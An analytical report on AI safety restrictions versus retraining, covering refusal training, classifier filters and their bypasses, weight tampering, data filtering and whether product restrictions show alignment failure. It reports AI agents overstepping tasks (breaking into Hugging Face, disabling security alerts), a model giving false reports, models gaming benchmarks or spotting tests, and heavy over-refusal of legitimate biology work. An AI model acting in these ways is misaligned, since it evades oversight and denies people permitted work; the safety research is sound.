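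A developer can respond by blocking some kinds of work for all users. At launch, GPT-6 Astra would review code and write fixes, but OpenAI said it would refuse to write "proof-of-concept exploits", which demonstrate that a flaw is real. Such a rule takes a useful tool away from security researchers. OpenAI acknowledged that the stricter safeguards on GPT-6.2 may constrain some of the researchers' work, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026). The rule also doesn't stop attackers completely, because they can still use code reviews to find flaws.

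Developers vet users because they need to know who is asking before they can serve defenders fully. They can then train a model to respond differently based on what they know about the user. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk.

Anthropic originally restricted Mythos Preview partly because it lacked safeguards it trusted enough for a general release, and it later developed those safeguards. The more lasting reason is that Anthropic still can't tell from the text of a request whether the person wants to repair a system or attack it, so it continues to vet people who want the full hacking abilities. Vetting can fail because an approved organization may have a dishonest employee or lose control of an account. Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days, which gives it a chance to detect such misuse, though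 possibly only after the model has helped.

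## What experiments show about retraining, filtering and removing knowledge

When Anthropic and OpenAI released their strongest models, they changed training, filters and access rules together, so outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed. Researchers can separate these effects in experiments by retraining a model and leaving everything else alone, or by adding a filter without changing the model's weights, and then counting harmful answers and needless refusals. Most of these experiments concern dangerous information, such as help with weapons, because people can fairly easily agree on which answers count as failures.

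### From refusals to safe completions

Refusal training usually starts with fine-tuning on examples of good responses, including refusals. In OpenAI's version, a model writes these examples with the relevant safety policy included in the request. OpenAI removes the policy before training on the examples, so that the model learns to apply it without being shown it. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

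This method depends on judging what the user wants. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two wordings of the same technical question about setting off pyrotechnics. OpenAI's o3 model answered the neutral wording in full but refused the suspicious-sounding one. If a question has both legitimate and harmful uses, a model that can only comply or refuse will either withhold useful help or reveal too much.

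OpenAI replaced this approach in GPT-5 with "safe completions", which focus on whether the answer is safe. The model can answer fully, give only general information, or decline and suggest an alternative. During reinforcement learning, each answer gets a safety score and a helpfulness score between 0 and 1, and the reward is the two multiplied together:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose a detailed answer scores 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 1 for safety but only 0.1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.1. A general answer that leaves out the dangerous details might score 1 for safety and 0.6 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.6, so training favors it over the other two.

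Yuan and colleagues tested the change on two pairs of models. The first pair differed only in the type of safety training. The second pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, also differed in many other ways. Human reviewers compared each pair's answers to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts about illicit behavior.

| Human reviewers' judgment | Refusal training (matched pair) | Safe completions (matched pair) | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
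|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer was safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Answer was the more helpful of the two | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The matched pair is the better evidence, and it shows a large gain in helpfulness and a small gain in safety. The remaining failures also tended to be less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. But in the matched pair, safe-completion training did slightly worse on openly malicious requests about illicit behavior, though Yuan and colleagues thought the extra failures were probably minor.

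*ALTSTEER* (2026) reports that researchers are increasingly training models to explain their refusals and offer safer alternatives, partly because plain refusals have proved brittle.

### How well training holds in long conversations

A model that handles a first question well may still fail on later ones. *TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) tested this with 500 medical scenarios reviewed by two physicians. In each, a user described a serious condition, said they planned to treat it themselves and asked for help with medication. The user then asked two ordinary follow-up questions, which were the same for every model.

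The eight models, which included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave unsafe guidance in 26.4% of first answers, 63.0% of second answers and 53.1% of third answers. Of the 2,915 conversations that began with a fully safe answer, 61.4% later turned unsafe. Grok 4.3 had the lowest share, 24.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, 96.2%, so training or other differences between models evidently matter a great deal.

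Under the study's strict standard, an answer that named a suitable drug counted as unsafe even if it also told the user to see a doctor. GPT-4o graded the answers, but its labels agreed with the physicians' on 94.3% of a sample, so grading errors can't explain most of the result. Jamil and Schmitt tested the models without system instructions and turned off extended reasoning where they could, so finished products may do better. The models also predate GPT-6 Astra.

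Models can be less safe in much longer conversations. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested three open-weight models, from OpenAI, Meta and Google, on one medical request and one about weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing a harmful goal.

| Point in the conversation | Share of safe answers, across models and requests |
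|---|---|
| First answer | 85–100% |
| Sixth answer | 38–61% |
| 51st answer | 15–44% |

The models kept getting worse even when the simulated user's messages became milder. Salmani and Lewis suggest that a model's own earlier concessions, still in its input, make further ones more likely. That would help explain why Microsoft's five-turn limit worked on Bing, since each reset removed the earlier conversation. However, the study is a small proof of concept with only two requests and one automated judge. OpenAI estimates that its models stayed over 95% reliable in difficult long conversations. This suggests that targeted training can do much better, though OpenAI tested a different kind of conversation and used its own standard.

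### What later training undoes

Developers usually update a model after its safety training, and other companies adapt open-weight models to new purposes. *DataShield* (2026) found that after fine-tuning on harmless instructions, models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones but were more likely to comply with the harmful ones.

Fine-tuning a model for medical use can also make it less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that three families of medically fine-tuned models were less safe than the general models they came from, while a fourth, UltraMedical, was safer. The damage is therefore avoidable, but a developer has to test for it. This matters for a company like Character.AI, which switched to retraining other developers' models to save money.

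People who deliberately try to remove safety training succeed more often. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defenses. It scored the tampered models from 0 to 1, with higher scores for fuller and more convincing answers to harmful requests, and counted only attacks that lowered a model's score on a general knowledge test by at most 10%. Every model scored at least 0.74 under the most effective attack against it. The attackers had full access to the weights, which users of a hosted product such as ChatGPT don't have.

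*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, describes safety fine-tuning as a "wrapper" that suppresses a model's abilities without removing them. On this view, later training can bring back dangerous abilities by weakening the wrapper, without teaching the model anything dangerous. The same idea led researchers to try keeping dangerous knowledge out of models from the start.

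### Constitutional Classifiers

A filter avoids some of these problems because it keeps working even if the model becomes more compliant. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) introduced Anthropic's best-documented filters. The "constitution" is a written list of harmful and harmless subjects. For chemical weapons, it forbids help with obtaining restricted chemicals but allows explanations of high-school chemistry. Anthropic used language models to generate many examples of each subject, then trained one classifier to check users' requests and another to check the model's answers.

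In automated tests, a model with these classifiers refused more than 95% of attempts to get around its safeguards, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers increased refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

Anthropic also invited 405 people to attack an earlier prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions with a single method. But that prototype refused far more harmless requests than the later version, so the human test and the low refusal rate come from different systems. One attack seemed to succeed because a programming error let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. A good classifier can fail if the product around it is faulty, much as xAI's limits failed wherever it had not installed them.

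*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) greatly reduced the computing power that classifiers need. The final system first checks the model's internal activity as it writes, which takes very little computing power. Only suspicious conversations, about 5.5% of traffic, go to a larger classifier, which reads the request and the answer together. The table compares the final system with an updated version of the original design and two intermediate systems. In the table, a serious flaw is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

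| System | Serious flaws found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Added computing, relative to the original design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on requests and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier for both | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Internal check, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

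If the original design added about 24% to running costs, the final one would add less than 1%. That is probably the clearest improvement in the table. The gain in security is less certain because people made fewer attempts on the final system. At the first system's rate, the 198,000 attempts on the final system would have revealed about four serious flaws, so finding only one could partly be luck.

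The classifiers can also be beaten. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the reward program, with much effort and automated tools, found general methods that defeated the third system in the table. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) goes further, saying that such defenses fall to attacks that take few resources to find. Rathi works at Anthropic, so the company's own researchers disagree about how strong its filters are.

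### The cost in harmless requests

A refusal rate of 0.05% across all traffic can still mean frequent refusals for the few users, such as biologists, who regularly ask about viruses or toxins. Cunningham and colleagues found that their internal check flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) measured how often 19 models refused requests about protein design. Some requests involved ordinary human proteins, while others involved the same kind of task, still for legitimate research, with toxins or proteins from dangerous organisms. Another 15 requests were clearly harmful. The models refused 20.0% of the harmless requests overall, but the rate varied widely.

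| Model | Refused, harmless | Refused, research on dangerous organisms or toxins | Refused, clearly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

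Mistral Large 3 rarely refused harmless requests because it rarely refused anything. Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused nearly all clearly harmful requests and answered nearly all harmless ones, which shows that a model can do both. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 refused harmless requests more than twice as often as Opus 4.6, although Opus 4.6 had already refused all the clearly harmful ones.

Even a low refusal rate can make agents fail many tasks, because one refusal can stop a whole task. If an agent had to make 20 requests per task and the model refused 3% of them at random, nearly half of its tasks would fail.

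These figures can't show whether training or filters caused the refusals. All of Anthropic's refusals on the clearly harmful set came from content filtering outside the model, and its refusals of other requests were so uniform that Weidener and colleagues suspected a filter there too.

Training alone can also cause severe over-refusal. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) compared a small open-weight reasoning model with two versions that had extra safety training. Those versions were better at refusing harmful goals that a user had spread across a long text. But on XSTest, a set of safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, the refusal rate rose from 1.6% to 41.2% in one version and to 36.4% in the other.

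Leading developers' models now mostly pass that kind of test. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that six recent models scored close to the best possible result on the classic over-refusal tests. The biology results show that a model can do well on general questions and still be nearly unusable for a particular profession.

### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

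Filtering pretraining data means removing documents on a dangerous subject before the model learns from them. The largest open test is the work of researchers at EleutherAI, a nonprofit laboratory, and Britain's AI Security Institute. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on filtered and unfiltered data. (Kyle O'Brien, the first author, is not the O'Brien of *Deployment corrections*.)

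The filtering had up to two steps. A program first looked for documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. In the stricter version, the researchers removed all of these documents, which made up 8.42% of the main training data. In the other version, a classifier checked some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

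The researchers tested the models on harmless biology questions chosen because the ability to answer them indicates dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did much worse on these questions than the unfiltered one, and about as well on general knowledge. They did no better than chance on a harder version of the test that didn't let them compare a list of possible answers.

The filtered models also resisted later training on the missing subject. The team trained them on text about it for 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment of the weights, using about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). The models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles did not bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly undid one of those earlier safeguards.

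O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many for someone who already has the equipment. They think good training data would be harder to get, since the collection they used, with its related datasets and tests, cost more than $200,000 to make. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), which studied models trained on protein sequences instead of ordinary text, supports the idea that data is the main obstacle. Once a filtered model had trained on the withheld data, the researchers found no measurable difference between it and an unfiltered one.

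Filtering also failed when the prompt contained the missing information. The filtered models could answer questions well about a scientific abstract they were given, so a chatbot that searches the web might regain much of the knowledge its developer filtered out. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of dangerous subjects, helped with this problem. But no combination of safeguards the team tried withstood further training combined with information supplied in the prompt.

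Rathi and Radford made the filtering more precise by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. Their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing, compared with about one-thirtieth for document filtering. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, but commercial models are far larger than any in these experiments. The filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did, which eases an earlier concern that a model has to know about a danger to recognize it.

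Filtering the data is cheap, but its main drawback for a company with a harmful product already on the market is the delay, because it only affects models that the company has yet to pretrain. In the meantime, the developer can add a classifier to its current model and plan to filter the data for the next one.

### Erasing concepts from image models

Developers can also try to remove a specific ability from a finished model. In image generators, this is called concept erasure. The developer aims to change the model so that it can no longer draw, for example, nudity or a particular artist's style, but can still draw everything else. If erasure worked fully, the model would be unable to draw the erased concept even without a filter.

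Concept erasure has so far worked best under narrow conditions. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) found that existing methods did well when users asked for an erased concept in text. With other kinds of input, the concept came back more than 90% of the time in tests where the attacker had full access to the model. Users of a hosted service don't have that access, so they would be less likely to recover the concept. The finding still matters for a product like Grok, where people supplied photographs as well as text, because most erasure research has tested only text.

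Erasure can also remove too little or too much. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) notes that text-based methods can miss other ways of describing a concept. Methods that also learn from example pictures cover more, but they may suppress unrelated things that look similar. Few tests measure that loss, so a developer could easily choose a method that seems strong and then find that the generator has trouble with harmless pictures.

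Later updates can also undo a safety fix. *SPQR* (2025) found that harmless fine-tuning could bring back an image model's unsafe behavior while the quality of its pictures stayed the same or improved. A developer that checked only picture quality after an update would miss the problem.

### Harms that don't depend on forbidden facts

In the experiments on filters and missing knowledge, failure means that the model gives out information it should have withheld. That definition works fairly well for weapons but poorly for many of the harms in real products, because a companion chatbot can make a teenager dependent on it without telling them anything secret or dangerous.

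A sentence that is harmless to one person can harm another. Salmani and Lewis mention Tessa, a chatbot that the National Eating Disorders Association in the United States withdrew after reports that it had recommended cutting calories to people recovering from eating disorders. Millions of people read similar advice in magazines. Tessa followed fixed rules, but a generative model could make the same mistake, and neither a list of banned subjects nor a filtered dataset would be likely to prevent it, because the chatbot has to take account of who is asking.

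Removing medical knowledge from a model could even make things worse. In one *TAF-MED* scenario, a user has a dental abscess with facial swelling. A model without medical knowledge couldn't recommend an antibiotic, but it might also fail to recognize that the user needs urgent care. The best answer requires medical knowledge and good judgment about how to use it, which only training can supply.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts but not for tendencies, such as being abusive or going along with harmful requests. They base this on other studies, in which models trained on data without toxic text were sometimes easier to push into bad behavior. If the researchers are right, filtering wouldn't have fixed OpenAI's agents, whose main fault was going beyond their tasks. The agents needed hacking skills to break into Hugging Face, but the agent that switched off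 security alerts during a routine repair didn't need any.

Retraining experiments come closer to measuring these harms because they can test how a model responds to a distressed or persistent user, but they too score only text. Jamil and Schmitt cite a US survey in which 14% of recent users of AI for health information said they had skipped a visit to a doctor or other provider, but they point out that this doesn't establish that people act on what a chatbot tells them. To find out, researchers would have to follow users over months and compare those who had the retrained model with those who had the old one. A developer could do this during a gradual release, with users' consent, by measuring how many sought help, how much time they spent with the chatbot and whether they felt better or worse.

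## When a restriction shows that alignment methods failed

Developers rarely publish controlled experiments on the models behind their best-known failures, so outsiders often take a restriction on a product as a sign that the model's training failed. Some of the ten cases so far support that inference better than others.

| Case | Where the harm arose | Did retraining come first? | What the developer restricted | Has it lifted the restriction? |
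|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | Long conversations confused the model | Not known | Length and number of chats | Largely, within four months |
| Google Photos | Gaps in the training data, by Google's account | Not known | Labels for gorillas and other primates | Not by 2023, the last clear test |
| Gemini | Google's own tuning | Yes, if the tuning was retraining | All images of people | Yes, after six months to a year |
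| Character.AI | The replies, the open-ended format, or both | Probably, in a separate model for teenagers | Open-ended chat for minors | No |
| ChatGPT | Answers to teenagers and people in distress | Yes, with published results | Access during set hours; some features and accounts | No, and OpenAI has announced more |
| Grok | Requests that xAI had allowed | No sign of it | Free use, then some edits of real people | No |
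| Replit | An agent with access to live data | No sign of it | The agent's access to live data | No sign of it |
| OpenAI's research agents | Rewards in training, and weak isolation | Not known for this fault | Training runs, tools and internet access | Both pauses ended, but the internet ban remained |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Possible misuse by attackers | Not known | Access, to selected organizations | Partly, through similar models with safeguards |
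| GPT-6.1 Astra | Overstepping and false reports | Yes, on the model before it | The whole release | No, but a successor came out |

"Failed" here means that a developer tried retraining and the model still didn't behave well enough for the users it had. It doesn't mean that no amount of training could have worked, and it excludes companies that never tried retraining. On the public record, only Gemini, Character.AI, ChatGPT and GPT-6.1 Astra might qualify.

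### The argument from cost

A company that restricts its product gives up something it would rather keep, such as users, features or revenue. Successful retraining removes the harm without these losses. So a company that restricts its product must have been unable to fix the behavior by retraining.

A restriction is most persuasive as evidence that alignment methods failed when the company gives up a lot by imposing it. Character.AI would probably not have withdrawn its main product from minors if it had trusted the separate model it made for them, although the lawsuits gave it another reason to withdraw it.

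But a high cost shows only that a company took some danger seriously, and the danger may have little to do with how the model behaves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, discusses Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's list of safety decisions that had cost the company commercially. The list includes delaying Mythos and putting very strong biological safeguards on Anthropic's models. In both cases Anthropic was mainly worried about what people would do with the models. Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were substantial, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to act as it did in several cases, including some that the public couldn't see.

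A restriction is also, at most, evidence of what the developer believed at the time. A developer without a good test may restrict a model that retraining has already fixed. The developer's public explanation may not settle whether alignment methods failed, either. Mowshowitz repeats a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, about a letter the company sent to Congress. In it, Anthropic wrote that incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back. A company has an obvious interest in blaming misconfiguration, because fixing a test's configuration is easier than retraining a model.

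### When a restriction is weak evidence

When a company restricts a system within days, the restriction is weak evidence about whether retraining works, because the company has had no time to try it. O'Brien and colleagues expect developers to contain an incident before they repair its cause, so a competent company would restrict the system quickly even if it were sure that retraining would work. Some restrictions need no human judgment. In one of the paper's hypothetical scenarios, a developer's system automatically shuts out most customers when users mark more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory. The staff establish only after the shutdown that the model is at fault.

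A restriction is also weaker evidence that alignment methods failed when the developer gives up little by imposing it. Google gave up very little when it blocked a few animal names, and minors made up less than a tenth of Character.AI's users by their stated ages. Developers also give up less when they withdraw a model soon after release. O'Brien and colleagues point out that Microsoft's Tay and Meta's Galactica were online so briefly that few other products had come to depend on them. They worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw a model once many customers have built on it. Keeping such a model offline for months would be much better evidence of a fault the company couldn't repair than withdrawing Tay was.

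Legal restrictions can be unrelated to training. When export controls apparently interrupted access to Mythos 5, for example, the model would have behaved the same for a bank in Ohio as for one in Germany. X's country-by-country blocks on Grok are similar. The law may be a response to bad behavior by AI systems, but a company's compliance doesn't show whether its own retraining worked.

A restriction is also weak evidence about how well training worked when the harm comes from the product's format, as Character.AI suggested about open-ended chat, or from what the user wants. A restriction against misuse is some evidence that the model doesn't reliably refuse harmful requests, but very little evidence that it behaves badly with honest users.

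Many restrictions have more than one cause, and a news report may mention only one. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) attributed OpenAI's August pause to Astra's progress in coding and cybersecurity, which made the pause look like a precaution. The next issue linked the slower pace to the attack on Hugging Face, so someone who read only that issue would have seen a failure instead.

A company's decision to keep a model internal is even harder to interpret. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers an unreleased model called Model 2, which Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* also discusses. A company might hold back such a model because it misbehaves, because it is expensive to run, or because a better one is nearly ready. Unless the company gives a reason, the lack of a release is weak evidence for any of these explanations.

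### When it is stronger evidence

The best evidence that alignment methods failed would come from a developer that set a standard, retrained the model, published how often it still fell short, and then restricted it for that reason. None of the ten cases fits. Character.AI seems never to have published results for its model for teenagers. OpenAI published results for its work on distress, but they showed a large improvement, and it added restrictions for teenagers anyway. GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest, because OpenAI had trained the model's predecessor to stay within its tasks, tested the new model for the same behavior, and canceled it when it did worse. But OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the scores.

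It also matters whether the restriction matches the conditions in which the model misbehaved. Microsoft's five-turn limit on Bing did, because Bing misbehaved in long sessions. A company worried about legal exposure or computing costs might have limited Bing in many other ways, so the match is good evidence that Microsoft was responding to the model's behavior. It is poor evidence that retraining had failed, because Microsoft acted ten days after the launch and soon relaxed the limit. Only the history of a case can show whether the company had already tried to fix the behavior by retraining.

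A restriction is stronger evidence that alignment methods failed if it stays in place through several new models, because each model gives the developer another chance to fix the behavior and lift the restriction. This inference holds only if the developer wants to lift it. Google had little reason to restore the gorilla label, so the length of that block is weak evidence. An equally long ban on Gemini generating images of people would have been much stronger evidence.

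A developer's treatment of its older models can also help show whether its alignment methods failed. O'Brien and colleagues note that a developer may need to withdraw earlier versions along with the current one if it isn't clear that going back would solve the problem. A developer that does this suspects a fault in its general methods or in something the versions share. OpenAI instead canceled GPT-6.1 Astra and kept selling GPT-6 Astra, which suggests a fault that had become worse in one version. But the summer hold on its largest training run suggests doubt about the methods themselves, because OpenAI had not yet trained that model.

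### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability from new evidence, shows how much these differences matter. The numbers here are illustrative and don't come from any of the cases.

Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that a developer's retraining failed or didn't, which is odds of 1 to 1. The developer then restricts its product. If developers are twice as likely to do that when retraining has failed, the odds become 2 to 1, or a probability of 67%. Two years later the restriction is still in place. If a restriction is five times as likely to last that long when retraining has failed, the odds become 10 to 1, or 91%:

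odds after the evidence = 1 × 2 × 5 = 10, and 10 / (10 + 1) ≈ 91%

The same calculation is easier to follow with 200 imaginary developers, half of whose retraining failed.

| | Retraining failed | Retraining did not fail | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Imposed a restriction | 60 | 30 | 67% |
| Kept it for two years | 30 | 3 | 91% |

Multiplying by 2 and then by 5 assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent once it is known whether retraining failed. Both among developers whose retraining failed and among those whose retraining did not, whatever else led some of them to impose a restriction must not also affect how long they kept it. The fivefold figure must describe restrictions that developers have already imposed, because a restriction has to exist before it can last.

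Real cases often break this assumption, because a restriction on a feature of little value is easy to impose and to leave in place. Suppose most of the 30 developers whose retraining did not fail had restricted such a feature, and 15 of them never lifted the restriction. There would then be 30 long-lasting restrictions after a failure and 15 without one, so the probability of failure would be 30 out of 45, or 67%. Knowing that a restriction had lasted two years would not have changed the estimate. The Google Photos case has roughly this problem, because the label's low value could explain both why it was blocked and why the block lasted.

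The result also depends on the starting estimate. Someone who at first put the chance of failure at 20% would end up at 71% with the original figures, not 91%. If the law had required the restriction, a developer would have been equally likely to impose it whether or not alignment methods had failed, so its existence shouldn't change the odds.

Privately testing the model with the restriction turned off and publishing the results would be far more informative than leaving the block unexplained for another year, unless the model behaved better because it recognized the test.

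### The reply from safety engineering

Safety engineers have a more basic objection to the argument from cost. They would often restrict a hazardous system even if its operator were well trained, so a restriction doesn't have to mean that alignment methods failed. O'Brien and colleagues similarly note that modern safety engineers prefer to design out hazards rather than respond to accidents.

The usual statement of this idea comes from workplace safety. *Hierarchy of Controls*, guidance from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), ranks five kinds of protection by their general effectiveness. The AI examples below are loose analogies.

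| Level | In a workplace | In an AI product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Elimination | Stop using a toxic chemical | Leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data; give an agent no access to live data |
| 2. Substitution | Use a safer chemical | Offer a less capable model |
| 3. Engineering controls | Enclose the machine | Put a filter around the model; run an agent in a sandbox |
| 4. Administrative controls | Set rules and train the staff | Write system instructions; train the model to refuse |
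| 5. Personal protective equipment | Hand out gloves and masks | Give parents settings that they must turn on |

Refusal training belongs near the fourth level because the hazard is still present and safety depends on good conduct, as it does when a worker is trained to handle acid carefully. The comparison isn't exact, since retraining changes the model itself and might sometimes amount to substituting a safer one. But in experiments, later training has brought back harmful answers. This suggests that the ability to give them often stays in the weights, so the fourth level fits better.

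On this view, a developer is about equally likely to add a restriction such as Replit's separate databases whether the training was good or bad, so the restriction is hardly evidence about the training. Factories likewise put guards on saws however well they train their workers.

The hierarchy also helps explain why so many developers choose filters and permissions after release. An archived version of the guidance, *Hierarchy of Controls*, explains that elimination and substitution reduce hazards most but tend to be the hardest to add to an existing process, though they may be cheap and simple while the process is still being designed. A developer that discovers a harm after release has usually missed the chance to leave something out of the model cheaply, and an engineering control is the next best option. Its choice therefore depends partly on when it found the harm.

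This reply works best when a company can remove the hazard and keep the product. A furniture factory can change its solvent and sell the same chairs. Character.AI couldn't remove open-ended conversation from a companion chatbot without losing most of what the product offered, so ordinary good practice doesn't fully explain its ban. The reply is also less convincing when a developer relies on training and then changes its mind. Separate databases would be sensible around any agent, but a company that had long given its agents wide access because they were trained to use it properly, and then removed it, would have revealed something about its confidence in the training.

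### Why the absence of a restriction proves little

Conversely, a lack of restrictions doesn't show that a model is well aligned. The developer may have trained it well, failed to look for problems, or decided that a restriction would have too many drawbacks. The model may also be too weak to do serious harm.

The last possibility was central to an outside review of Anthropic. The company's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that Anthropic's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Its first claim was that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around Anthropic's oversight unnoticed. Much of the rest of the argument depends on that claim, because an absence of observed misbehavior is reassuring only if the models couldn't have hidden it.

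On behalf of METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, but they credited this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

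Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the text. According to METR, Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during that process. The review's conclusion is also fairly unwelcome to Anthropic, so there is little reason to suspect that the company shaped it.

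It matters a great deal whether low risk comes from good behavior or from limited ability. Suppose one model attempts something seriously harmful in one task out of 10,000 and succeeds half the time, while a second attempts it in one task out of 100 but succeeds only once in 200 attempts. Both cause serious harm in one task out of 20,000, so a company that counted only the harm would see no difference. If a later version of the second model tried just as often but succeeded half the time, it would cause harm in one task out of 200, a hundred times as often, even though its training was no worse. More skill could at most double the first model's rate of harm, because it already succeeds half the time.

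Alignment tests are supposed to tell these two models apart by measuring how often each one tries. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. She writes that companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to know whether training has merely taught the models to game them. METR (2026) also warned, in a March review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, that a model's awareness of being tested may weaken the results. In its August report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than it believes.

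A company with a rule for when to add safeguards may still fail to notice that the rule applies. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) examined the danger that AI could speed up AI research too quickly for people to manage. METR had much more access for this review, including to extensive unpublished data from Anthropic. It again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but it thought they might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If they had, Anthropic's lack of a stronger response would have been due to how it measured its models, not how well it had trained them.

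A restriction can also be missing when everyone assumes it is there. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August report and downgraded a verdict it had reached in February. If no harm came of those exchanges, the classifiers were not the reason. The models' training was at most a small part of the reason, because people paid to give feedback on a chatbot presumably had little reason to ask it for a weapon.

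## How restriction changes incentives

Restricting a model changes how much its developer would gain by training it further. A company that has shut out a group of users no longer faces most of the consequences of harming them, which weakens its incentive to fix the fault, but it also earns nothing from them, which strengthens that incentive. The relative size of these effects helps determine whether the company ever fixes the fault.

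### The developer's trade-off

A developer that restricts a product loses revenue and users, while retraining takes money and time. Neither removes all the harm, so the developer also has to account for the harm that remains.

In an example with invented numbers, a companion app's teenage users bring in $4 million a year after running costs, and harm to them is likely to cost the company $20 million a year in lawsuits and fines. Retraining and testing every new model for teenagers would cost $10 million a year and prevent 80% of the harm. Banning teenagers would require $1 million of age checks and prevent 85% of the harm, because some teenagers would get past the checks.

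| Millions of dollars a year (invented) | Do nothing | Retrain | Exclude teenagers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost revenue | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Cost of the measure | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Harm the company still pays for | 20 | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 20 | 14 | 8 |

Excluding teenagers is the cheapest choice, although retraining would also be well worth the cost compared with doing nothing. If the other numbers stay the same, exclusion remains cheaper as long as the group brings in less than $10 million a year.

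The ban then weakens the case for retraining the model. Retraining would have cost $10 million and prevented $16 million of harm before the ban, but afterward it would prevent at most $2.4 million, or 80% of the $3 million that remains. A company that considers only its own costs would stop the work, leaving the teenagers who got past the age checks with a model that nobody was improving for them.

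If the group brought in $25 million a year instead, exclusion would cost $29 million and retraining would be the cheapest choice. A company that had already banned the group in an emergency could gain by spending up to $25 million a year on a repair that let it lift the ban. For the first group, the limit would be $4 million. When a restriction blocks something valuable, the company can therefore have a financial reason to fund the research needed to lift it. Google's two restrictions fit this pattern, since it repaired and relaunched Gemini's images of people but never brought back the gorilla label.

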